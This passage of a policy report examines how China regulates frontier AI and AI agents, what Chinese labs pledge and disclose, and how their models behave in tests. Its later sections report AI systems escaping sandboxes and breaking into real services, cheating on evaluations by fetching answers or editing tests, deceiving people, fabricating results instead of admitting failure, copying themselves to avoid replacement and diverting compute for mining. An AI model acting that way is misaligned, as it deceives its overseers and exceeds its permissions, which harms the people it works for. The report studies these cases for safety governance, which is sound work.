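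The third edition came out on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), it keeps the earlier structure, which classifies risks, then sets out technical measures, then governance measures. A column in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, describes its contents in more detail. Agents and robots are now separate categories of risk. Under an appendix, the operator gives an agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its riskier actions, and when the agent is retired, the operator cancels its credentials and ends any processes it left running. The framework grades risks on five levels and discusses real cases of models that cheated in evaluations or refused to shut down. It also counts threats to the state's ideology and supply-chain cuts caused by foreign export controls as AI risks.

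A company that followed the appendix would contain its agents in much the way that Western safety researchers recommend, but no company has to follow it. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman described the framework's contents as recommendations when he presented it the next day. The framework's practical importance depends on whether its ideas are included in rules that companies must obey, which Sheehan and Singer thought likely.

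In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users are to keep the final say over agents' decisions. Reuters calls these provisions rules, while the Indian newspaper Mint calls them guidelines. Neither reports a test that agents must pass or a penalty for developers who fall short, so the policy is best read as a statement of what the regulators expect.

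In July 2026 the national standards authority approved a plan (number 20263116-Q-252) for a binding standard called "Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications" (宜, 2026, *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*). The CAC is in charge of it, and the lead drafters are China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre. They are supposed to turn broad prohibitions into technical requirements that a laboratory can check, and regulators could then use these requirements to decide which agents may enter the market. The risks the drafters have in mind include agents that exceed their permissions, misuse their tools or drift from what the user intended. In September Reuters reported that the drafting had begun.

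The regulators seem to be concerned about more than mistakes by shopping assistants. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, Reuters reported. If the standard includes a test for this, Chinese companies will for the first time have a legal duty to check for a form of loss of control.

Meanwhile the industry ministry has used its power over which devices may connect to the telephone network to supervise AI agents closely, but the supervision covers consumer products. Its notice, published by early November 2026 and described in Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规*, applies to phones, tablets and wearable devices with a built-in agent. Before going on sale, a device must pass checks on fraud and on how the agent works with the device. Before upgrading the agent on devices already in use, a manufacturer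 must send the ministry a plan with the timing, the number of users and the security measures, and it must report back afterwards.

On 4 November 2026 Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others also signed a pact on AI agents with a state-run telecommunications academy. The pact provides for monitoring and for emergency cut-offs when an agent behaves abnormally. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) describes it as a pact of self-discipline, so the signatories have set themselves the duty to keep it.

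### Reporting incidents and vulnerabilities

General cybersecurity rules add duties that do not depend on filing. The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to organisations that run networks in China. They cover events that damage networks, systems or data and harm the state, society or the economy. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious incidents within one hour, and ordinary companies must inform the provincial cyberspace office of them within four hours.

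If an AI agent broke into a company's server and did enough damage, the company would have to report it like any other break-in. The company probably wouldn't have to report an agent that tried and failed to escape its sandbox, because no system would have been harmed. Safety researchers would want to know about such a near miss, since it may be the only warning before an agent succeeds.

Rules from 2021 cover vulnerabilities, the flaws in software and hardware that attackers exploit. Manufacturers must report a flaw in their products within two days to a platform of the industry ministry, which passes the information to the police and the national emergency response centre. The rules encourage but do not require anyone who finds a flaw in another company's product to report it to the state. The finder generally may not publish the details before a fix is available, and may not disclose an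 unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's manufacturer.

These rules matter for frontier AI because the strongest models can find such flaws in large numbers. A Chinese company that used a model to search its own products would have to share the results with the state soon afterward. This helps get flaws repaired, but it also lets the state learn early about weaknesses that an attacker could use.

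### In-house and military use

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 expressly excludes companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Alibaba would have nothing to file for a model that only its own engineers used. The same seems true of a service sold only to customers abroad. The Measures also don't mention the publication of model weights, which is how most users outside China get a Chinese model.

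The exemption is sensible because it lets laboratories experiment without asking permission, and the Measures give innovation and security equal weight. It also matters little to a regulator concerned with what the public reads, because nobody outside the company sees the model's answers. But an agent can do damage before anyone offers it for sale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A Chinese company running a similar evaluation would not have had to file the model first.

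The exemption would also benefit a company with a stolen model. The Measures require providers to use foundation models from lawful sources, so the company could not honestly file the model. It would not have to file if it kept the model in-house.

The Measures contain no military exemption, but the PLA does not need one because they cover only services offered to the public. Neither a model on a closed military network nor one that Alibaba uses only in-house is such a service, so the filing requirement and its tests apply to neither.

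The general laws treat companies and PLA laboratories differently. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules made by the Central Military Commission, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. A company that uses a model in-house is still subject to both laws in full, so it has to secure its networks, report serious incidents and cooperate with civilian inspectors. A PLA laboratory answers to the Commission on all of these matters. The two clauses show who makes the rules for the PLA, but not how strict those rules are. The Commission could require more testing than the CAC does, or none.

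The MSS is a civilian ministry, so the clauses on military networks and data do not cover it. On paper, the Cybersecurity Law applies to its networks, and the law on state secrets also applies to any that hold classified material. It is unclear whether CAC officials could in practice inspect a network on which the MSS plans its operations. The ministry's contractors are legally ordinary companies. But a contractor that adapted a model for a provincial bureau would be supplying a single government client rather than the public, so it would probably have nothing to file either.

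The newer rules on agents have roughly the same limits. The planned mandatory standard applies to agents offered to the public, and the industry ministry's notice applies to devices that people buy. Neither would cover an agent that a company uses to write its own software, or one that the MSS uses against a foreign network.

### Large models in government offices

Civilian government departments are an intermediate case because they are part of the state, but published rules cover their use of AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission issued these rules, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, in October 2025 as a "basic reference" for government departments at all levels. The guidelines list 13 uses, from answering the public's questions and drafting documents to predicting disasters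 and helping law enforcement officers with their cases.

For common tasks such as drafting, departments should use only models already on the market that the provider has filed with the CAC. This recommendation means that the tests for public chatbots also affect what civil servants use. For specialised work, including law enforcement, departments may train models on their own data. Before putting any system into service, they should test its algorithms, answers, functions, settings and connected data, and check it for vulnerabilities. They should also keep and audit logs, prepare for emergencies, report incidents and treat the model as an assistant to officials.

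This is more than the Interim Measures require for in-house use, and it shows that the Chinese government sees a need for care when the state itself is the user. But the testing is again general, and the list does not include dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The guidelines also encourage departments to try out agents but set no limits specific to agents.

Under the guidelines, counties should in principle use the models of the government above them rather than set up their own. Ministries with their own chain of command down to the local level should coordinate their models, data and computing power. The MSS has worked more like such a ministry since the reforms of 2016 and 2017. If it followed the guidelines, a provincial bureau could not simply install a model of its choice.

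It is unclear whether the guidelines apply to the MSS. They neither name the security organs nor exclude them. They address government departments at all levels and the central organs of the Party and the state, which, read literally, would include the MSS. The passage on law enforcement also describes work that MSS officers do, such as searching for leads and writing case reports. The PLA is not a government department, and nothing in the text suggests that the guidelines are meant to cover it.

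Even if the guidelines apply to the MSS, they leave its most sensitive work to another authority. Classified material must stay off ordinary networks and out of unclassified models. The guidelines' only sentence on AI in classified systems calls for steady progress in line with the requirements of the national secrecy administration. Because the administration's job is to prevent leaks, its requirements would give the MSS a reason to guard a model's weights and keep the model on an isolated network. But the administration has no obvious reason to ask whether the model could act against its operators' intentions.

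## What the labs have promised and what they publish

The filing rules cover only services for the public, but companies can promise more than the rules require. Two joint pledges matter for the Chinese companies. Developers from several continents made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Neither is limited to models that the public uses, so both could in principle cover a model that a company keeps in-house.

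### The two pledges compared

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them. The drafters had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, so *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) says their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. Some Chinese companies joined later. MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese names, apparently including MiniMax, when the British government updated the list in February 2025.

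The December pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, contains the text and lists the signatories. All 17 are companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and DeepSeek (listed as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name), but not Moonshot. No military or security body signed either pledge.

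| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks at every stage of a model's life, and keep investing in evaluation | Test each model before release or update, with priority for general abilities and for uses such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Red lines | Define which risks are intolerable, and do not develop or deploy a model that would exceed them | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
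| Transparency | Publish a safety framework that explains how the company assesses risks and when it would hold a model back | Disclose safety measures, and tell the public about a model's capabilities, limitations and risks |
| Organisation | Set up accountable governance | Name a leader responsible for safety, and create specialist teams |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Encrypt operational data, control access to it, run regular penetration tests and prepare for incidents |
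| Open models | No specific clause | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects |

Signatories of both pledges promise red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The Chinese companies promise it for every release and update, but their pledge is weaker on what testers should look for. Its stated priorities include reliable reasoning, which would matter to a hospital or a bank, but not help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The companies also promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots and to share what they find. This commits them to research on loss of control, but not to checking each new model for it.

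The biggest difference concerns red lines. Under the Seoul promise, Zhipu would have to decide how much help with making a pathogen is too much, publish that limit, and withhold any model it could not keep below it. Baidu could keep the Chinese promise even if it chose its own baseline, kept it secret, and released the model anyway. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to boost the economy and was trying to move past its crackdown on technology companies.

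The Chinese signatories promise more on security than the Seoul signatories do. They commit to encryption, access controls and penetration tests, in which hired attackers probe a company's systems for weaknesses. These measures would help protect model weights as well as customer data, although the text never mentions weights.

The Chinese companies repeated their pledge at the World AI Conference in July 2025, under the network that represents China in international talks on AI safety. According to AI Frontiers, the new version puts slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign it. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the industry alliance later organised separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, which 13 companies signed.

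### When a signatory does nothing

The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and companies that break them risk mainly embarrassment. Signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026), a post on a blog about AI in China, reports that an independent tracker found no evidence by then that Zhipu had acted in any of the five areas the commitments cover. Zhipu still used the pledge to attract investors, noting in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing that no other Chinese AI company had signed at the Seoul summit.

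AI Frontiers found that compliance was patchy worldwide, but judged that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments.

The Chinese pledge has no deadline, audit or penalty. Its signatories call it self-discipline and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", without saying who these are or what they could do. Still, companies might hesitate to ignore it because the industry ministry backs it. Singer notes that the same alliance produced a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 whose recommendations later fed into binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, a company that had kept its promises would have less to change.

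DeepSeek's case suggests that a company faces few consequences for not signing. China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom both signed in 2024, and both state-owned groups later invested in DeepSeek even though it did not sign in the second round.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed public comparison of what the companies do. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. They grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

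Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F against fixed standards. Most of them work in North America or Britain, and one, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety organization in Beijing. Each graded only the domains they knew well and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains to get the scores below, where a C is 2.0 and a D is 1.0.

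| | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | D- | D- | F | F | F |
| Score | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
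| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |

Even Anthropic, which received the highest overall score, fell far short of what the reviewers wanted. The three companies that received failing scores were xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French), and the institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI and Mistral but far below Anthropic.

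The overall scores are a poor guide to how a company would treat a stolen model. Z.ai and Alibaba did best in current harms, a domain that depends heavily on how a company's own models perform on safety benchmarks. Another company would have trained the stolen model, so the good behaviour of Alibaba's Qwen models is little evidence of how Alibaba would handle it. The grades for risk assessment are more relevant. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, outside review of those tests and rewards for people who find flaws. All three Chinese companies failed, and the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. xAI scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba overall, but slightly higher on risk assessment and on its safety framework.

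The reviewers listed highlights for Z.ai and Alibaba but none for DeepSeek. They considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and noted that it had some arrangements for responding to incidents and for reducing the risks of using its models in-house. They described Alibaba as open about its models' tendency to act against their operators' intentions, and credited it with safety work in both the team that builds Qwen and the group's security department. Both companies' grades for safety frameworks rose slightly because they have dedicated safety teams.

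Z.ai's grade fell from D in the previous edition, in December 2025, to D-, and DeepSeek's fell from D to F. Alibaba's stayed at D-. Z.ai said at the time of the previous edition that it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Six months later, it still received an F for existential safety.

These grades mostly reflect what the companies make public. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has no way to assess how companies protect their weights. This affects the comparison with the PLA and the MSS, which would get failing grades for their secrecy whether or not they were careful.

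The institute didn't grade Baidu. It chose companies based on their rank on a public leaderboard of AI models in April 2026, their continued investment in frontier models, and the need to cover North America, Europe and Asia. It doesn't mention Baidu, whose models presumably ranked too low. DeepSeek was also outside the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its research ambitions. Baidu's absence therefore doesn't reflect on its safety practice, but it does make Baidu harder to assess than Alibaba or Z.ai.

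### Why the Chinese companies have no published safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for, what results would worry it and what it would then do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not, and neither has Mistral. The essay *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* states that no leading Chinese company has published one.

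The simplest explanation is that nobody with power over the companies has demanded a public safety framework. A company that files a model gives its test report to the regulator but does not have to say publicly what would make it stop. The Future of Life Institute found that companies in the United States and Europe published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Its index also attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment rather than their own leadership. One reviewer called their reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

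This fits what Graylin and colleagues heard at the 2026 conference in Shanghai, where companies treated safety as compliance. Developers told Graylin that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. A company with this attitude has no reason to write a safety document that no regulator will read. Graylin also found comparatively little attention to the misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

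Regulation can't be the whole explanation, however. Mistral is subject to European law and has no framework, while Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish one, regardless of what Chinese law required. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that Beijing could use its existing powers to make such frameworks compulsory, and that doing so would serve the Party's stated goals for AI. If Beijing did, the companies might produce them quickly, as they did with the paperwork for filing. But a framework written for a regulator might not change how a company treated a model the regulator didn't know about.

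### How often the companies publish test results

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis released a count of how often Chinese companies publish safety test results. It covered 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine are the five companies discussed here and ByteDance, Tencent, MiniMax and StepFun. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), 741 of the models were meant for products and 116 for research.

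For each release, the researchers checked model cards (short documents that accompany a model), launch notes and technical reports. They counted a disclosure only if it gave a specific finding about a named model, such as how often it produced harmful text, how well it resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safeguards) or whether it had dangerous capabilities. They did not count a statement that the company had tested the model.

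Only 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent, had such a result. The company published it at or before launch in nine cases, and it came later in the other 22. A delay matters most for an open-weight model, because people may download the weights before they learn of a problem.

The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Neither The Indian Express nor Baptista's *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* accounts for the remaining 13. These probably came with some safety information that was too general to count as a result, or that the researchers could not match to the specific model.

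DeepSeek's public statement on how it trains its models, for example, would not count. In it, the company says it evaluates safety, simulates attacks, manages risks internally and uses special training data to bring its models into line with human values. All of this may be true, but an outsider cannot use it to check any particular model. The documents released with DeepSeek's v3.2 model did not mention safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run some without disclosing them, and that nobody outside could tell.

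The count measures disclosure, not testing, as Baptista stresses in a report for Reuters. It also treats every version of a model as a separate release. If Alibaba published a model in eight sizes and gave jailbreak results only for the largest, the count would show one disclosure in eight. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their individual percentages because the companies name and divide their models differently. News reports give only the totals, so they do not show whether Z.ai discloses more than Baidu or Alibaba. SemiAnalysis did not make the same count for American companies, though several publish long safety reports for their major models.

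SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with public tests for all three of the most serious dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This finding covers only the companies' best models, so it cannot be a side effect of counting small ones.

No company would publish a report on a model it had stolen, so any tests of that model would be private. The count doesn't measure how many private tests the companies run, but it does show that outsiders have rarely had the chance to check whether the companies' tests are any good. It is therefore risky to assume that a company would test a stolen model competently.

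### Safety research by the companies

Z.ai has produced most of the notable research. In 2025 Tang Jie, one of its founders, co-wrote a position paper on "superalignment", the problem of getting AI systems that are much more intelligent than people to follow human intentions. The paper proposes a way to think about the problem, not a finished solution. In 2024 Tang and the company's chief executive, Zhang Peng, took part in international meetings of AI scientists. Zhang signed a statement on red lines for AI, and Tang signed one that called AI safety a global public good.

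Z.ai has also reported reward hacking in its own coding agents, where an agent scores well in training without doing the task properly. For instance, an agent told to repair a program might change the program's tests instead. Z.ai described measures against this when it published GLM-5.2. This is ordinary engineering, because an agent that cheats is a bad product, but it also addresses an early form of the problem behind loss of control. Because the work has commercial value, a company would probably do it on a stolen model too if it meant to use the model for coding.

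In August 2026 Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3, publishing the results of its own tests of the model's skill at cyberattacks. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding and confirming software vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored higher than any other model. On two tests of exploiting vulnerabilities, it did much better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind Anthropic's Mythos. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found nearly 2,500 vulnerabilities in real software. The company also opened a public ledger that shows the status of each disclosure and launched a service that scans open-source projects for similar flaws.

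Because the same skill could help attackers, Z.ai decided to release the model in stages. Subscribers to its coding products got access first. Selected security firms were to test the model in controlled conditions, other developers would then be able to connect their own software to it, and Z.ai would publish the weights only after finishing its safety tests. On its own servers, Z.ai uses a classifier and a program that monitors the model's reasoning to catch attempts at misuse. Neither covers downloaded copies, so for those Z.ai relies on extra training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests while still helping defenders.

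Inferential Gap believes that this was the first time a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release because of safety concerns. The blog praises Z.ai for this but objects that the company indicated the weights would follow two weeks after launch, which put pressure on the testers to finish by a fixed date. It also objects that Z.ai did not say whether it would test the model with its refusals removed. A user can remove them cheaply by finding and suppressing the signals inside the model that lead it to refuse. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model 11 days after launch, only a few days sooner than Z.ai planned, but had not presented the delay as a safety measure.

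GLM-5.3 is still good evidence that Chinese companies sometimes do more than the regulator asks. No Chinese rule required Z.ai to measure how well its model could attack a network or to delay publishing the weights. But this was only one staged release. To show that the approach has become routine, Z.ai would have to keep taking such care with models of this kind, including GLM-5.4, which it has since released, according to Willison (2026).

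The company made its largest promise in an internal letter in July 2026, when Tang announced that Z.ai would spend on the order of 10 billion yuan, about $1.5 billion, on mechanistic interpretability. This research tries to work out from a model's internal calculations why it behaves as it does. The spending would be more than a third of the roughly $4 billion that the company was raising from new shares at the time. Tang wrote the letter after a turbulent week for Z.ai's share price, partly to justify spending on long-term research, so investors were probably among its intended readers. Inferential Gap suggests watching whether Z.ai hires many interpretability researchers. If it did, those researchers could also study the inner workings of a stolen model, an ability few other recipients of such a model could match.

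Both the staged release and the letter came after 3 June, so the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not consider them. Z.ai's grade might have been somewhat higher if they had.

### Research by the institutes

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a joint framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025, and the laboratory also released results from its own risk evaluations. AI Frontiers describes this work as building on other countries' best practice. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, an evaluation system with hundreds of benchmarks. Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing has developed ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that covers catastrophic risks and agents that act on their own.

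Concordia AI runs a platform that independently evaluates the safety of frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The finding doesn't show that any company changed a model because of the evaluations.

Crediting the companies with the institutes' work would make them look more careful than they are and blur the comparison with the PLA and the MSS. A military laboratory can read a published framework and copy its tests just as Alibaba can, so the institutes' research makes it easier for anyone who reads it to be careful. The testing that a company's own engineers do routinely could set it apart, but outsiders can see much less of that.

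### The companies' reply to their critics

People in the Chinese industry reject much of this criticism. Early in 2026, as several companies prepared new models for the Lunar New Year, industry insiders argued that Chinese developers reduce AI risks in their own way, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. They said critics should consider the cultural context instead of judging these developers by Western standards.

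An index that rewards published frameworks and whistleblowing policies favours companies that regulate themselves in public, as American developers have long done. A Chinese company may do similar work but report it only to the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. In the December 2025 edition of its index, the reviewers praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, and the institute judged that these rules gave Chinese companies stronger accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

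The argument is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. A model that helps someone grow a pathogen is equally dangerous in China and the United States, and a test for this need not depend on either country's politics. China's own regulators list loss of control and help with weapons among the risks of AI. Z.ai also chose to be judged by an international standard when it signed the Seoul commitments and advertised this to investors.

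A common test that neither side saw as the other's would remove much of the disagreement. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Companies that object only to Western forms of scrutiny should accept such a standard more readily than those that object to any scrutiny.

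## How the labs' models behave and how incidents are handled

The Chinese companies publish few test results, so much of the best evidence about their models comes from tests run by outsiders. These tests show how readily the models help with an attack and how they behave as agents. A stolen model would have been trained elsewhere, so it matters more whether the companies notice when an agent misbehaves, stop it and tell anyone.

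### Tests of hacking and biology

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at such tasks, so its help could be useful to someone attempting them.

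The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was slightly more favorable to the same model, finding signs that GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Both results can be right, because a model may refuse a harmful question in a chat but still do harmful work when it is presented as a technical task.

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. On 41 of these flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable American models did so in 20 cases on average.

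The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models got past step 28. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A real company would be harder to break into, because the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker.

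Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores rank the models by ability and don't show which of them would have refused.

These results suggest that the companies' limits on misuse are weak. A company that stole a model from Anthropic would have to decide whether to keep its refusal training. Z.ai and Moonshot released models that help with attacks, which suggests that neither would make much effort to preserve another company's refusals.

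### Kimi K3 and the open sandbox

Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested how well Kimi K3 handled defensive security work, using AISI's free evaluation software, Inspect. The model discovered that it could reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code, downloaded the benchmark's official files and searched them for the solutions. AISI did not run the test, although The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that Kimi K3 had bypassed an AISI testing sandbox.

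Ticong reported in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) that the sandbox's network settings had left the route open. Frontier said it had not meant to allow internet access and called the opening a leak. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring the software. By both accounts, Kimi K3 did not break through a barrier or attack anyone.

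Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that the model's readiness to use the opening showed a lack of internal guardrails. In The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), he said that this lack makes the publicly available model "a very good hacking model".

His argument about guardrails would be stronger if other models behaved better. AISI defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach a goal, and every model it tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time. Over 475 runs each, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 14.1 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. One model ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. Kimi K3 also cheated in the Frontier episode, but one episode isn't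 enough to establish that it cheats more often than other models.

### Deception and self-copying in experiments

In a 2026 review of more than 200 documents, Reuters found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. The Straits Times ran the report as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Most of the cases come from controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures.

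In one of them, researchers from three universities and the security company 360 had agents bid for contracts in a simulated tender. Each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer wanted. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi K2 made at least one false claim in 88 per cent of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in 84 per cent. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, the three models' deception rates rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models in the same test produced similar results.

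Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied how 11 agents responded to broken tools and missing files. Agents on both Chinese and American models guessed, substituted other sources, simulated results or made up files instead of reporting failure. The researchers distinguished this from hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact, because these agents had information showing that the task had failed.

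Researchers at Fudan University reported in March 2025 that an agent running on an Alibaba model copied itself to another computing environment after learning that it was about to be replaced. Nobody had told it to. The experiments also included American and French models. No agent escaped to the wider internet.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that these were the warning signs American laboratories see, "in less capable systems". The problem therefore seems to come from the technology rather than from Chinese carelessness. Anyone running a stolen American model would face it too, and an engineer at Alibaba and an officer in a PLA laboratory would both have to check whether the agent's reports of its own work were true.

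### What the companies report about their own agents

Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, went through the technical papers that Chinese companies published in 2026 for his newsletter AI Under Heaven. He found all of them struggling with reward hacking. A paper by Alibaba's Qwen team in June called it an "inevitable consequence" of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. The companies differ in how much they tell about what their agents did:

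| Company | What it reported about its agents |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | They looked for answers outside the evaluation, reached GitHub by other channels when access was denied, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems |
| Z.ai, Xiaomi | They used network access that their sandboxes allowed to look for answers outside the evaluation, including on GitHub |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 attempted to leave its sandbox to get answers |
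| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed systems during early testing; nothing on leaving the sandbox |
| MiniMax | Its models gamed their rewards in mathematical proofs and chatbots; nothing on leaving the sandbox |

DeepSeek's account is the most candid. The behaviour occurred in the system that DeepSeek uses to train its products, so it was a failure in the company's own operations rather than the result of a researcher's experiment. The Straits Times reports that the company tightened its access controls in response.

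Alibaba's result comes from a paper that the business group behind Qwen published in late September. The group compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tried to leave the sandbox most often. It did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful, but the company did report that its own model also made such attempts.

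In an earlier case, ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, acted without instructions to connect an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and divert computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped the activity, and the developers described the episode publicly. Reuters found no evidence that the agent had established itself on the outside machine or spread further.

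ROME's developers failed to contain it, but the monitoring worked. This is some of the most useful evidence about how a company would handle a stolen model, because a security system that detects unusual network traffic does not depend on who trained the agent. The company's monitoring would still apply to a stolen model, even though the refusal training and good benchmark scores of its own models would not.

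The sandboxes look less reassuring, because they let Z.ai's and Xiaomi's agents search the internet for answers. Training a coding agent often requires some access to outside software, so an open connection is not always a mistake. But a company that contained a stolen model in the same way would be relying heavily on someone noticing what the model did online.

### American incidents for comparison

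American companies have had worse incidents and disclosed more about them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping their sandbox through an internal service that had internet access, Colville notes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, called the break-in "the first true AI safety incident". The Next Web reported that models from Anthropic and Meta had also escaped test environments and hacked real companies. In August, AISI told OpenAI that agents in a routine test had gone beyond its scope 19 times. OpenAI published the finding and said two cases involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models.

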